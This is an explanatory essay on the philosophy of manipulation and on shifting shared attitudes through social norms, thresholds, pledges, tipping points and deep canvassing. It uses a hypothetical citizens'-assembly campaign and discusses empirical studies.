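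Jason Hanna and others prefer an objective standard, which makes the film manipulative whatever its makers believed. But this standard might also count honest mistakes as manipulation. A campaigner who passes on a wrong figure in good faith gives people a false belief, and it would be harsh to call her a manipulator. Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. A possible compromise is to use the influencer's standards only if they reflect a serious attempt to consider what is good for the other person, which would rule out Egon's standards. Werner doubts that anyone can make this condition precise without asking whether the influencer's beliefs are valid, a question Noggle had hoped to avoid.

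### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent in 1986, imagined a patient who is not convinced that he should take a drug but takes it because his doctor has made it clear that she will be upset if he refuses. She has neither persuaded him nor made it overwhelmingly hard to refuse. Cases like this suggest a scale of pressure, with rational persuasion at one end, coercion at the other and manipulation in between.

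The supporters at the neighbour's door fit this description, but the professor does not pressure anyone. Most proponents of the pressure account would not see the professor as a counterexample, since they claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

The account may also cover too much. In another of Barnhill's examples, two shoppers grab the same coat at a clearance sale. One glares at the other and tells her to let go or she will be sorry. The other shopper doesn't think he will hurt her, but she lets go anyway. Barnhill calls this intimidation, not manipulation. Joel Rudinow had suggested a narrower rule in 1978, under which pressure is manipulative only if the influencer aims it at a weakness he thinks will leave the target unable to resist.

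One could then say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This covers many more cases than either account alone, but it does not explain why people use the same word for both.

### The influencer's state of mind

Perhaps people who trick others and people who nag them share an attitude. Marcia Baron argued in 2003 that manipulativeness is a vice in Aristotle's sense, one of two extremes with a virtue between them. Manipulative people go too far in trying to influence others, or do it in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. People with the opposite vice interfere too little, for example by letting a drunken guest drive home without trying to stop him. This describes manipulative people well, but it also fits others who go too far, such as someone who uses coercion or a colleague who keeps presenting sound arguments after being asked to stop. In 2014 Baron more specifically described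 a manipulator as someone who aims to get others to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it.

Klenk turns a similar idea into a full definition. Manipulators, in his view, are careless about whether their method reveals reasons, i.e. whether it helps people to recognise the reasons they have and act on them. (An emotional appeal can do this as well as an argument can.) To avoid manipulating someone, an influencer has to meet two conditions:

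1. She would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to that person.
2. The method she chose does reveal reasons to that person.

The politician who does not care about the environment breaks the first condition. Her arguments revealed reasons, but she used them because they won votes, and would have dropped them if something else had won more. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares this to bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The husband and the film-makers are careless in the same way. But Klenk says a marketer who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a medicine need not be manipulating anyone, even if he does not care about the aims of the people who read it.

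Taken literally, the second condition seems too strict, because a conscientious teacher whose explanation confused the class would break it. Jongepier and Klenk also admit that the account may be too far from how people ordinarily talk. For example, it implies that parents often manipulate their small children, since they just want the children to put their coats on and don't explain why. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not always a moral problem.

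An advantage of the account is that it allows for unintended manipulation, since people can be careless without planning to mislead anyone. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. It seems plausible that Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to. Similarly, an algorithm might test many versions of a website and keep whichever one gets the most people to vote for a certain candidate, without intending anything. Some philosophers say that such a system manipulates people only in a loose sense. If carelessness is enough for manipulation, the system may manipulate people in the full sense, or the fault may lie with designers who took too little care to prevent it.

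### One definition or none?

Noggle has since tried to bring trickery and pressure together. His book *Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure produces akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) had already made the main claim, that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically.

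This is right about the neighbour if she thinks she ought to hold out and signs in a moment of weakness. But she might calmly decide that signing is worth it for quiet evenings, and then it is hard to say what her mistake was. Jongepier and Klenk point out that pressure often gives people a good reason to yield. Noggle could answer that the campaign's supporters have then struck a bargain with her rather than manipulated her. But they rang the bell just as often in either case, and it would be strange if they had manipulated her only when she signed out of weakness.

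Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that no definition will work because manipulation is a cluster concept, meaning that cases belong to it by resembling clear examples rather than by having a fixed set of features. In Cohen's view, seeing something as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a machine. The comparison fits better if the influencer gets into someone's head, exploits a psychological weakness, conceals something, causes effects the target does not want, or behaves in a way nobody would expect in the situation. Felicia Ackerman had reached a similar conclusion in 1995. A cluster concept can include both Iago and the nagging teenager, but it helps less with borderline cases because it implies that there is no sharp boundary.

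The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants to define manipulation because he proposes a legal right against it. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), a chapter of his book on the subject, suggests that manipulation is influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Sunstein offers this as an approximation that captures many cases. A law needs to define only the kinds of manipulation that a government should regulate. Even so, a court would have to decide whether a film like the campaign's respects its viewers' capacity for such choice, and the definition doesn't make that easy.

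### The four tactics compared

The verdicts in the table are what the definitions seem to imply, since none of these philosophers has considered the assembly campaign.

| Account | One-sided leaflet | Frightening film | Fake neutral expert | Nagging neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: hidden influence | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gorin: failure to track reasons | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
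| Renzo: interference with responding to reasons | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Noggle in 1996: trickery by the influencer's standards | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hanna: trickery by an objective standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faden, Beauchamp and King: pressure | No | No | No | Yes |
| Baron: a vice of excess | Probably not | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Klenk: carelessness | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
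| Noggle in 2025: inducing a mistake | Yes | Depends | Yes | Depends |
| Cohen: cluster concept | Slightly | Fairly | Strongly | Fairly |
| Sunstein: disrespect for reflective choice | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Probably |

The fake expert is manipulative on every account except the one based on pressure. The leaflet is harder to classify. Readers can see that it comes from the campaign and could easily look up what the trial cost, so it is not hidden influence. But the writers left the cost out because they knew it mattered, which is trickery by Noggle's 1996 standard. For Klenk, whether the leaflet is manipulative depends on whether the writers would have printed empty slogans if those had worked just as well.

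The nagging neighbours are manipulative on the pressure account but not on the trickery theories, unless they also claimed, falsely, that the whole street had already signed. The verdict on the film depends heavily on its makers' state of mind. On Noggle's 1996 account, the film is not manipulative because they were sincere, but viewers cannot easily check this, and the film frightens them just as much either way. Klenk's account gives a better answer. It counts the film as manipulative because the makers chose it for its effectiveness, even though they believed that the fear was justified.

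### When is manipulation wrong?

Even if the film is manipulative, the campaigners may not have been wrong to release it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an interrogator who could trick a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences, he must not trick her, a conclusion few philosophers accept.

A more common view is that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, meaning there is always some reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh. The interrogator may trick the terrorist if that is the only way to save the city, but he should use honest means if they would work just as well. On a weaker view, manipulation is only prima facie wrong, meaning we should presume it is wrong until we know more. Once we know about the bomb, the presumption disappears, and the interrogator has no moral reason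 to prefer an honest method. Baron combines the two views. On this combined view, misdirection in a game is not wrong at all, because the presumption doesn't hold there. Where the presumption does hold, there is a real reason against manipulation, which something more important may outweigh.

Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, denies that manipulation is always even somewhat wrong. He argues that no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another. For example, he counts it as manipulation when a host calms a nervous guest's insecurities by non-rational means. His conclusion depends partly on this broad use of the word. Someone who thinks the host is being kind rather than manipulative can agree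 with Cohen that the host does nothing wrong and still hold that there is always a reason against manipulation.

Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong when it is. Harm can't be the whole explanation. In one of Barnhill's cases, a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. This does him good, but many people would still think it better to convince him honestly.

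A popular alternative is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's control over her own choices. But suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend seems to support her autonomy, yet it would have been better to help her honestly. Defenders of the autonomy explanation can reply that the friend undermined her autonomy briefly to protect it later. Sarah Buss, however, argues that manipulation need not undermine autonomy, because the target still makes her own choice.

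Others say that manipulators treat people as things. Mills writes that manipulators use reasons as "causal levers", and that a bad reason may suit them as well as a good one. In Renzo's subtler version, a manipulator needs the victim to keep thinking and choosing, and uses that ability for his own ends. This fits the professor's viewers, who were trying to judge the assembly carefully when the campaign took advantage of them. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) adds a welfare-based objection, that manipulation displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake.

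Sophie Gibert rejects all explanations of this kind. She thinks manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation, but only when it violates some other right. The professor, for instance, may violate viewers' right not to be deceived, but it is harder to name the right that the film violates.

Suppose the film wins the vote for the assembly, and the assembly then finds homes for thousands of families. If there is always some reason against manipulation, the campaigners might still be able to justify the film, but only if they could not have won honestly. They tested several versions, so they may well know whether a calmer and more accurate one would have won enough support. If it would have, they should have released it.

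## What is different about changing an attitude that a whole group shares?

Most accounts of manipulation describe what one person does to another, as Iago does to Othello. The citizens' assembly needs many people to accept it at once, and whether each person accepts it depends partly on what she thinks the others will do. Social scientists use the term "perceived norm" for what a person believes others in her group do or approve of.

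Many attitudes depend little on perceived norms. People can enjoy olives whether or not their neighbours do. But on Guala's account of institutions, a campaigner could get the town councils to follow the assembly just by changing what the councils expect of one another.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that nobody can change what counts as appropriate among strangers by acting alone, but that people can change it by deliberately acting together.

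### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran explained how an institution can survive even when most people privately want to be rid of it. He distinguishes a person's private preference, which she would express if nobody pressured her, from her public preference, which she conveys to others. He defines preference falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from the private one (*Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification*).

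Suppose 80 of the 100 officials in a ministry want the ruler to go, but each is afraid to say so unless most of her colleagues do. Each hears the others praise him and does the same, which gives the rest another reason to hide their opinions. The officials mislead one another about how much support he has, though nobody planned it and each lies only about her own opinion.

An institution like this can look strong until just before it falls. Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) describes how a government that seems unshakeable might lose its support after the opposition appears to grow slightly, even for a trivial reason. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran mentions that a few weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience he would never see the great revolution.

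Surprise is weak evidence for the theory, because a popular government and a secretly hated one can look the same from outside. A better test would compare what people privately think with what they believe others think. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) cites research showing that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. Their own study looked for a similar mistake in Saudi Arabia and tested what happens when people learn the truth.

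### What Saudi men believed about one another

In 2017 fewer than 15 per cent of Saudi women had jobs, and husbands usually made the final decision on whether their wives worked. Bursztyn and his co-authors recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and put them in sessions of 30, each drawn from one part of the city. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then offered the men a reward for correctly guessing how many others in the session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

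A random half of the men learned the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a mobile app that matches Saudi women with employers. The researchers phoned the men again three to five months later.

They also ran an experiment with a survey company that was recruiting about 300 women for a day's work. The company told some of the women, chosen at random, that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. It then let each woman choose between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls, which paid 20 per cent more.

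| Outcome | Without the information | Change with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Man signs his wife up for the app | 23% | +9 percentage points |
| Wife has applied for a job outside the home, months later | 6% | +10 |
| Wife has had an interview for one, months later | 1% | +5 |
| Woman chooses the job in the malls | 18% | +15 |
| Woman turns up to do it | 15% | +11 |

The rise in sign-ups came from the men who had guessed too low. Among them, the rate rose from 21 per cent to about 33 per cent, while the information made no difference to the others. The study was too small to show whether more wives found work.

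The information might have changed some men's own opinions as well as their beliefs about their neighbours, and the researchers did not ask for those opinions again. But the effect was about the same among men who had supported women's work from the start, so most of it probably came from the change in beliefs about neighbours. Men seem to have misjudged one another because they did not talk about the subject. In a further survey, those who rarely discussed it with friends and relatives had much larger misperceptions than those who often did.

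*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* asked male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh the same questions and largely replicated the underestimation. Questions about how a mother's job affects her family produced markedly different patterns, so a correction that works for one question may not work for a closely related one.

### How pledges helped to end footbinding

Telling people what others think helps only when they are wrong about one another. For centuries Chinese parents crippled their daughters by binding their feet, because they believed, correctly, that other families would not let their sons marry a woman with natural feet. Even parents who hated the practice, and knew that their neighbours hated it too, could not safely give it up alone.

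*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) explains how footbinding ended in China. The Manchu rulers tried to abolish it in 1665 with intimidating penalties, but failed. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Each promise made the other safer to keep, because a daughter with natural feet could now marry another member's son. Chinese reformers adopted the method, and a society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

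Two numbers matter in Mackie's account. One is the smallest number of families who would be better off giving up footbinding together, even if they could marry only among themselves. The other is the tipping point, the number of families who must give it up before natural feet become the better choice for everyone else. Suppose that in a district of 1,000 families these numbers are 100 and 400. A society of 250 families is then large enough to benefit its members but too small to change the district. If it convinces people that bound feet are unhealthy and that the rest of the world does without them, families will be willing to stop when fewer others have, which lowers the tipping point. Once it falls below 250, the remaining families will follow without signing a pledge.

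Footbinding disappeared quickly in the places that gave it up. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, 99 per cent of women in the group measured for 1889 had bound feet, compared with 94 per cent in the 1899 group and none in the 1919 group. Mackie's theory explains this speed better than a gradual change of taste would. But it's hard to say how much the pledges contributed, because China was changing in many other ways. In the countryside, for instance, the handwork girls did at home was losing its economic value at about the same time.

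Mackie predicted that pledges could also help end female genital cutting in Africa. In 1998 he learned that villages in Senegal had already invented the method without having heard of his article. According to Mackie, the pledge succeeded in the village of Malicounda, and nearby villages discussed the matter and then devised their own pledges.

### Granovetter's thresholds

People who have made no pledge have to watch what others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed that a lot can then depend on one person. He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before she will. A low threshold may mean that she is keen or that she has little to lose.

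Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

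If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. The instigator still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act first, so the riot ends with one rioter. Newspapers would probably report a mob of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the other, although the two crowds are almost identical.

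The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the number who have joined by step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the altered crowd only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower, so F(1) = 1 and the riot stops there.

Suppose someone props a shop dummy in a coat beside the broken window, and everybody takes it for a rioter. People now react to one more rioter than there really is, so the rule becomes r(t + 1) = F(r(t) + 1). The instigator joins, and she and the dummy look like two rioters, so both people with a threshold of 2 join. The number of real rioters goes from 1 to 3, 5 and 7, and in the end all 100 join. The dummy is needed only until three real people are rioting, because the person with threshold 3 will then join without it.

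The same thing could happen with 100 town councils deciding whether to follow the assembly's first ruling. If their thresholds matched those of the altered crowd, one council would follow it and the other 99 would wait. A false report that one more council had followed it would lead all 99 to follow it too.

Real groups are probably less delicate than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced Granovetter's strict thresholds with probabilities, so people sometimes join before their threshold is reached or fail to join once it is. Under the less random of their two main settings, someone with a threshold of 2 has about a 45 per cent chance of joining when only one person is rioting. So the stalled riot would probably start again without a dummy. They also describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. All of them are eager to act,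 but with strict thresholds nobody does, because no one will go first.

### How large a minority can tip a group?

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small group could overturn a convention among real people. They put 194 participants into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates, who secretly worked for them and always typed the same alternative name.

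When confederates made up less than 25 per cent of a group, an average of 6 per cent of ordinary participants used the new name at the end. When confederates made up 25 to 27 per cent, 72 to 100 per cent did. In one comparison between two groups, one extra confederate was enough for the new name to catch on.

The study had only ten groups, and the researchers do not expect the 25 per cent figure to hold everywhere. The participants had no attachment to either name, but people often care about their established customs. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), controlled experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in 2021 showed that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point.

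Researchers have since repeated the naming game with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their moves. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found that the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which name the group already used. In one case, the agents abandoned their convention without a committed minority. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, report a similar contrast within a single model. For one pair of conventions, 3 per cent of the agents could move the group in one direction, but moving it back took more than 63 per cent.

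These results may not carry over to people. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may be reproducing what their training data contained about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Ashery et al., 2025) mentions preliminary results from further tests but grants that more work is needed. Still, the experiments with people and with AI agents both count against the idea that one fixed percentage is enough to change any group, so the assembly's campaigners could not assume that winning over a quarter of the councils would be enough.

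Centola's participants had a good reason to switch, since many of their partners were using the new name. But they did not know that these partners worked for the researchers and would never switch back. Centola and his co-authors point out that governments can do something similar online, and mention research arguing that the Chinese government gave people incentives to pose as ordinary users and steer discussions.

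### When a false claim becomes true

Suppose that 20 per cent of residents will accept the assembly whatever anyone else does, and 20 per cent never will. The other 60 per cent will accept it if they believe that most people do. They don't currently believe this, so acceptance stands at 20 per cent. The campaign then announces, "Most people already accept the assembly." Everyone believes the announcement, so the 60 per cent accept the assembly too, and acceptance rises to 80 per cent.

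The campaigners have made a self-fulfilling claim, one that becomes true because enough people believe it. They knew it was false when they made it, so the announcement is easy to condemn if manipulation is understood as trickery. The result is more puzzling, since a year later residents accept the assembly because they correctly believe that most others do. They may still be wrong about how many people accepted it a year ago, but their acceptance no longer depends on that belief.

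Most lies, by contrast, stay false however many people believe them. If the campaigners had told people that a crooked draw was honest, the draw would still have been crooked. Viewers who trust the paid professor also remain mistaken about him for as long as they trust him.

The campaigners could have said nothing about how many residents accepted the assembly, or used honest ways to reach 80 per cent. These options answer a defence they might offer, which is that acceptance is stable at either level, so they shouldn't have to announce the number that defeats them. The truth would have been self-fulfilling too. If they had announced that only one resident in five accepted the assembly, the 60 per cent would have gone on waiting, and acceptance would have stayed at one in five.

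### Correcting, hoping and faking

The campaigners could not copy the Saudi experiment, because residents are not wrong about how many people accept the assembly. But they could use an anonymous survey to ask residents whether they would accept it if most other people did. On the figures above, 80 per cent would say yes, and the campaign could publish that result. It would accurately describe what residents are willing to do, and it would give the 60 per cent some reason to expect one another's support. They would also have to believe that the others had seen the survey and taken it seriously.

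The campaigners could also honestly say, "We want most people to accept the assembly by next spring," but residents would learn nothing about one another from it. A conditional pledge would do more. Residents would promise to follow the assembly's rulings only once half the population had signed. The 60 per cent could then sign without any risk of being left on their own, and together with the 20 per cent who are already willing, they would easily exceed half.

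A confident prediction is harder to judge. Suppose a respected mayor says, "Most people will accept the assembly once they hear that I expect them to." If she is right, her statement was true when she made it, even though saying it helped make it true. She has also told residents how her prediction is supposed to work, so they can still decide to prove her wrong. This seems honest, but it would be a bluff if she privately expected the assembly to fail.

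Campaigners could fake a crowd by inventing signatures, hiring people to fill a square or running AI accounts that pose as residents online. This would produce the same 80 per cent as the pledge. If there is always some reason against deceiving people, the campaigners should use the pledge, which deceives no one.

Under a dictatorship there may be no such alternative. The ministry's 80 officials cannot sign a pledge, because the police would arrest the first to sign, and nobody can run an honest survey. A faked demonstration might be the only way for them to find out that they agree. It would mislead them about how many people had already spoken out, but it would help them discover what their colleagues wanted. Many people would excuse this deception, and it seems easier to excuse than the campaigners' announcement.

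### Is it the lie, the lost decision or the fragile result?

The campaigners were wrong to lie in the announcement, but the lie does not account for everything that residents lost. Suppose the campaigners had relied on a poll in which a software error turned 20 per cent into 60. They would have made the same announcement in good faith, and acceptance would have risen in the same way. Residents who found out about the error could still reasonably complain that it had led them to treat an open question as settled.

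The residents also lost a chance to decide. A resident who hears that most people already accept the assembly considers whether to go along with them, rather than whether the country should have an assembly, because she thinks the others have already decided that. In fact they were all waiting for one another, and her choice would have helped settle the question.

How much this matters depends on what the followers wanted. Suppose everyone who would accept the assembly unconditionally also wants it, and everyone who would never accept it opposes it. If 50 of the 60 percentage points of followers would rather leave housing to the councils, 70 per cent of residents are against the assembly, and the false announcement has led 80 per cent to accept something that residents would have voted down. If 50 of the 60 would rather have the assembly, 70 per cent are for it, and the announcement gave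 residents what they would have chosen anyway. They still had no say, but their complaint is much weaker.

Residents can lose the chance to decide something as a group, even if no single resident in a country of millions had such a chance to lose. No single voter decides an election either, but a government that cancelled the election would still have taken something from the voters as a group.

Granovetter's example counts against the third possibility, that the result is bad because it is fragile. Once all 100 people are rioting, each can see 99 others, which is enough even for the person with the highest threshold. If someone exposes the dummy at that point, nobody has a reason to go home.

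The riot could also collapse if one person left. Suppose people leave when too few others remain. If one of the two people with a threshold of 2 goes home for good, the person with threshold 99 sees only 98 others and leaves too. The person with threshold 98 follows, and so on until only the instigator is left. The original crowd, which needed no dummy, would collapse in the same way if the person with threshold 1 went home, so a faked start does not by itself make the result less stable than an honest one.

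Exposure could still do damage if it made people angry enough to raise their thresholds. Where 70 per cent of residents secretly oppose the assembly, one honest survey could undo it, much as a true figure changed what the Saudi men did. The result is fragile in that case because people accept something they don't want, so the fragility is mostly a symptom of their not having decided. Fragility can't be the basic wrong, because a deception that was never discovered and produced a perfectly stable result would then not be wrong.

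Faked support is troubling mostly because it takes a decision away from people. The dissidents' fake demonstration is easier to excuse because the officials had no chance to decide until the demonstration created one.

### Steering a group without deceiving anyone

A group can lose control of a decision even when nobody deceives its members. In Granovetter's altered crowd, an organiser who knew everyone's threshold could find one of the two people with a threshold of 2 and give her honest reasons to join a little earlier. If her threshold dropped to 1, all 100 people would riot, 99 more than without that conversation. In practice, nobody knows a crowd's thresholds this precisely, but a campaign with good data might usefully guess which council to approach first.

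*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses "social proof", the tactic of exploiting people's tendency to follow the crowd. A real crowd can pressure people just as a faked one can. Noggle thinks the tactic can be manipulative even though nothing about it seems deceptive, and gives the examples of Nazi Germany and Jim Jones's People's Temple.

Noggle also distinguishes psychological manipulation, which works on someone's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which works by arranging the circumstances. Some situational tactics change the choices people make. For example, legislators may attach an amendment that makes a bill so unattractive that its own supporters vote it down. Other tactics change the result without changing anyone's choices, as when a party redraws electoral districts in its own favour. The political scientist William Riker called such tactics "heresthetic"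 and described them as "structuring the world so you can win".

Control of an agenda is one of Riker's main examples. Suppose that a parliament of 99 members has to decide who should rule on housing, and that it contains three groups of 33:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformers | Assembly | Expert agency | Councils |
| Planners | Expert agency | Councils | Assembly |
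| Localists | Councils | Assembly | Expert agency |

If members vote on two options at a time, the assembly beats the agency by 66 to 33, the agency beats the councils by 66 to 33, and the councils beat the assembly by 66 to 33. Whichever option wins, two-thirds of the members would have preferred one of the others. A speaker who wants the assembly can hold the first vote between the councils and the agency, so that the agency wins and then loses to the assembly. A speaker who wants the councils can put the assembly against the agency first, and the councils will then beat the assembly. The speaker can choose the result this way even though all the members know what they are voting on and vote for what they want.

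Riker saw nothing wrong with this. He describes the chairman of an aviation club who arranged a series of votes so that the club would lease the planes he wanted. Riker argues that the chairman could not have found a neutral order, because every order favours some outcome, and that it would be odd to expect him to choose one that worked against him. On this view, the club had no single will for him to override.

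Noggle finds the argument less convincing when Riker extends it to electoral districts. Even if there is no uniquely correct way to draw them, a map that shuts out a group of voters isn't necessarily as legitimate as one that represents them in proportion to their numbers. Noggle also reports the political theorist Andrew Sabl's objection that politicians can hide such tactics behind so much procedural detail that most outsiders have no good reason to spend the time needed to understand them.

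Publicity alone would not solve the speaker's problem. If the members knew how each order would turn out, a vote on the order would be a vote on the three results, and each result would again lose to one of the others. They could instead choose the order by lot, which is how the campaigners want to choose the assembly's members. Riker is right that no order is neutral, but a random draw would at least stop the speaker from choosing the one that suits her.

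## Can advocacy use emotion, pressure and new definitions and still be legitimate?

A rule that allowed campaigners only to give people reasons would condemn much of what people now admire. British opponents of the slave trade had good arguments, but they also circulated a horrifying picture of a slave ship and stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. The table sorts some admired campaigns by the means they used besides argument.

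| Means | Example | What it did besides giving arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | The abolitionists' print of the slave ship *Brookes*, 1788 | Horrified people who already knew that the trade existed |
| Pressure | The boycott of shops in Birmingham, Alabama, 1963 | Cost shop owners their Easter sales |
| Law | The US Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage, 2015 | Bound people who had not been persuaded |
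| Definition | The case for calling same-sex unions "marriages" | Changed which couples the word covers |

A defender of the rule could say that all four were somewhat wrong but excused by their results. That is hard to believe about the print. It is also unclear what the rule forbids, because a feeling can sometimes help a person see a reason.

### When an image helps people to see a reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which do not seem obviously manipulative even if viewers learn nothing new from them. A smoker may know that cigarettes cause cancer and still give the fact too little weight. Similarly, someone who appeals to the Golden Rule by asking "How would you feel if they did that to you?" offers no new facts, but the answer may be a good reason to stop.

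The *Brookes* print was a plan of a real ship, with hundreds of Africans drawn side by side on its decks. It probably understated the horror, since the ship had carried more people on an earlier voyage than the print showed. Feeling sick at the sight of it was a roughly fitting response to the trade.

Images are much worse at showing how common something is or who is to blame for it. Noggle discusses two notorious American campaign advertisements. The "Daisy" ad of 1964 showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and implied that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in the appeal to fear. Nuclear war deserves that much fear, but the child and the explosion were no evidence that Goldwater would start one. The "Willie Horton" ad of 1988 was about a Black man convicted of murder who committed more violent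 crimes while on leave from a Massachusetts prison. If one prisoner in 1,000 does this, viewers of an advertisement about him learn nothing about the other 999. The citizens' assembly film has the same fault, because it shows real hardship to viewers who are mostly in no danger of it.

The political theorist Keith Dowding would also forbid persuaders to appeal to emotions they do not share. This seems too strict. An abolitionist who had looked at the print every day for ten years might no longer feel much horror at it, but she could still honestly show it to others. It should be enough that she thinks the horror is warranted and has good grounds for thinking so.

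### Deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, a campaigner visits voters at home, listens without judging, and exchanges personal stories with them. The best-known test, by Broockman and Kalla (2016), took place in Miami, where the county had just passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. The 56 canvassers visited voters unannounced, said which organisation they came from, warned that the law might go to a public vote, and showed a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked each voter to describe a time when other people had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people's experience was similar. The whole visit took about ten minutes. Other voters, chosen at random, talked with canvassers about recycling instead.

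The researchers followed the 501 people in both groups who had come to the door. Those who had the conversation about transgender people rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly on a "feeling thermometer" than the other group did, and the difference lasted for at least three months. It was larger than the 8.5-point rise in Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The groups did not differ in their support for the law until the survey explained what "transgender" meant. After that, those who had the conversation were 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from -3 to +3. An attack advertisement lowered support in both groups, but the gap between them remained, and the advertisement's effect had disappeared by the three-month survey.

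A larger set of experiments found smaller effects, but its results are harder to reconcile with the reasons-only rule. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, compared two versions of a conversation about unauthorised immigrants. Both contained arguments and corrected common misconceptions, but only one included an exchange of stories. Voters who had the conversation with stories strongly supported an average of 33 per cent of the pro-immigrant policies in the survey, compared with 29 per cent among voters who had talked about something else. The version without stories had no detectable effect.

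Kalla and Broockman's explanation, drawn from psychology, is that people find a story harder to argue against than a claim, are less likely to suspect manipulation, and can become so absorbed in the story that they are less critical. This is a little worrying, because if nothing else were going on, deep canvassing would be a polite way to avoid people's scrutiny.

Later findings make this less likely. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) found that hearing about other people's experiences is enough to reduce prejudice, without being prompted to imagine oneself in their place. A true story about an immigrant's life is evidence, since a voter may not have known how a policy affects the people under it. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024)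 also found that canvassers were about equally persuasive whether or not they shared the voter's race or gender. So voters do not seem to have agreed just because the canvasser resembled them.

The way the canvassers chose their script also compares well with the approach of the assembly's film-makers, who went by support alone. During about six weeks of trials, the canvassers dropped a question about a time when the voter had shown someone compassion, because they felt it gave voters less understanding of what immigrants go through. This difference matters a great deal on Klenk's account, where the test is whether influencers care if their method reveals reasons.

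The effects of deep canvassing can be modest. The canvassing effects that Broockman and colleagues analysed averaged about 0.10 standard deviations. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports that conversations about jail policy had changed views a week later, but that the effects were limited after a counter-message and after six months.

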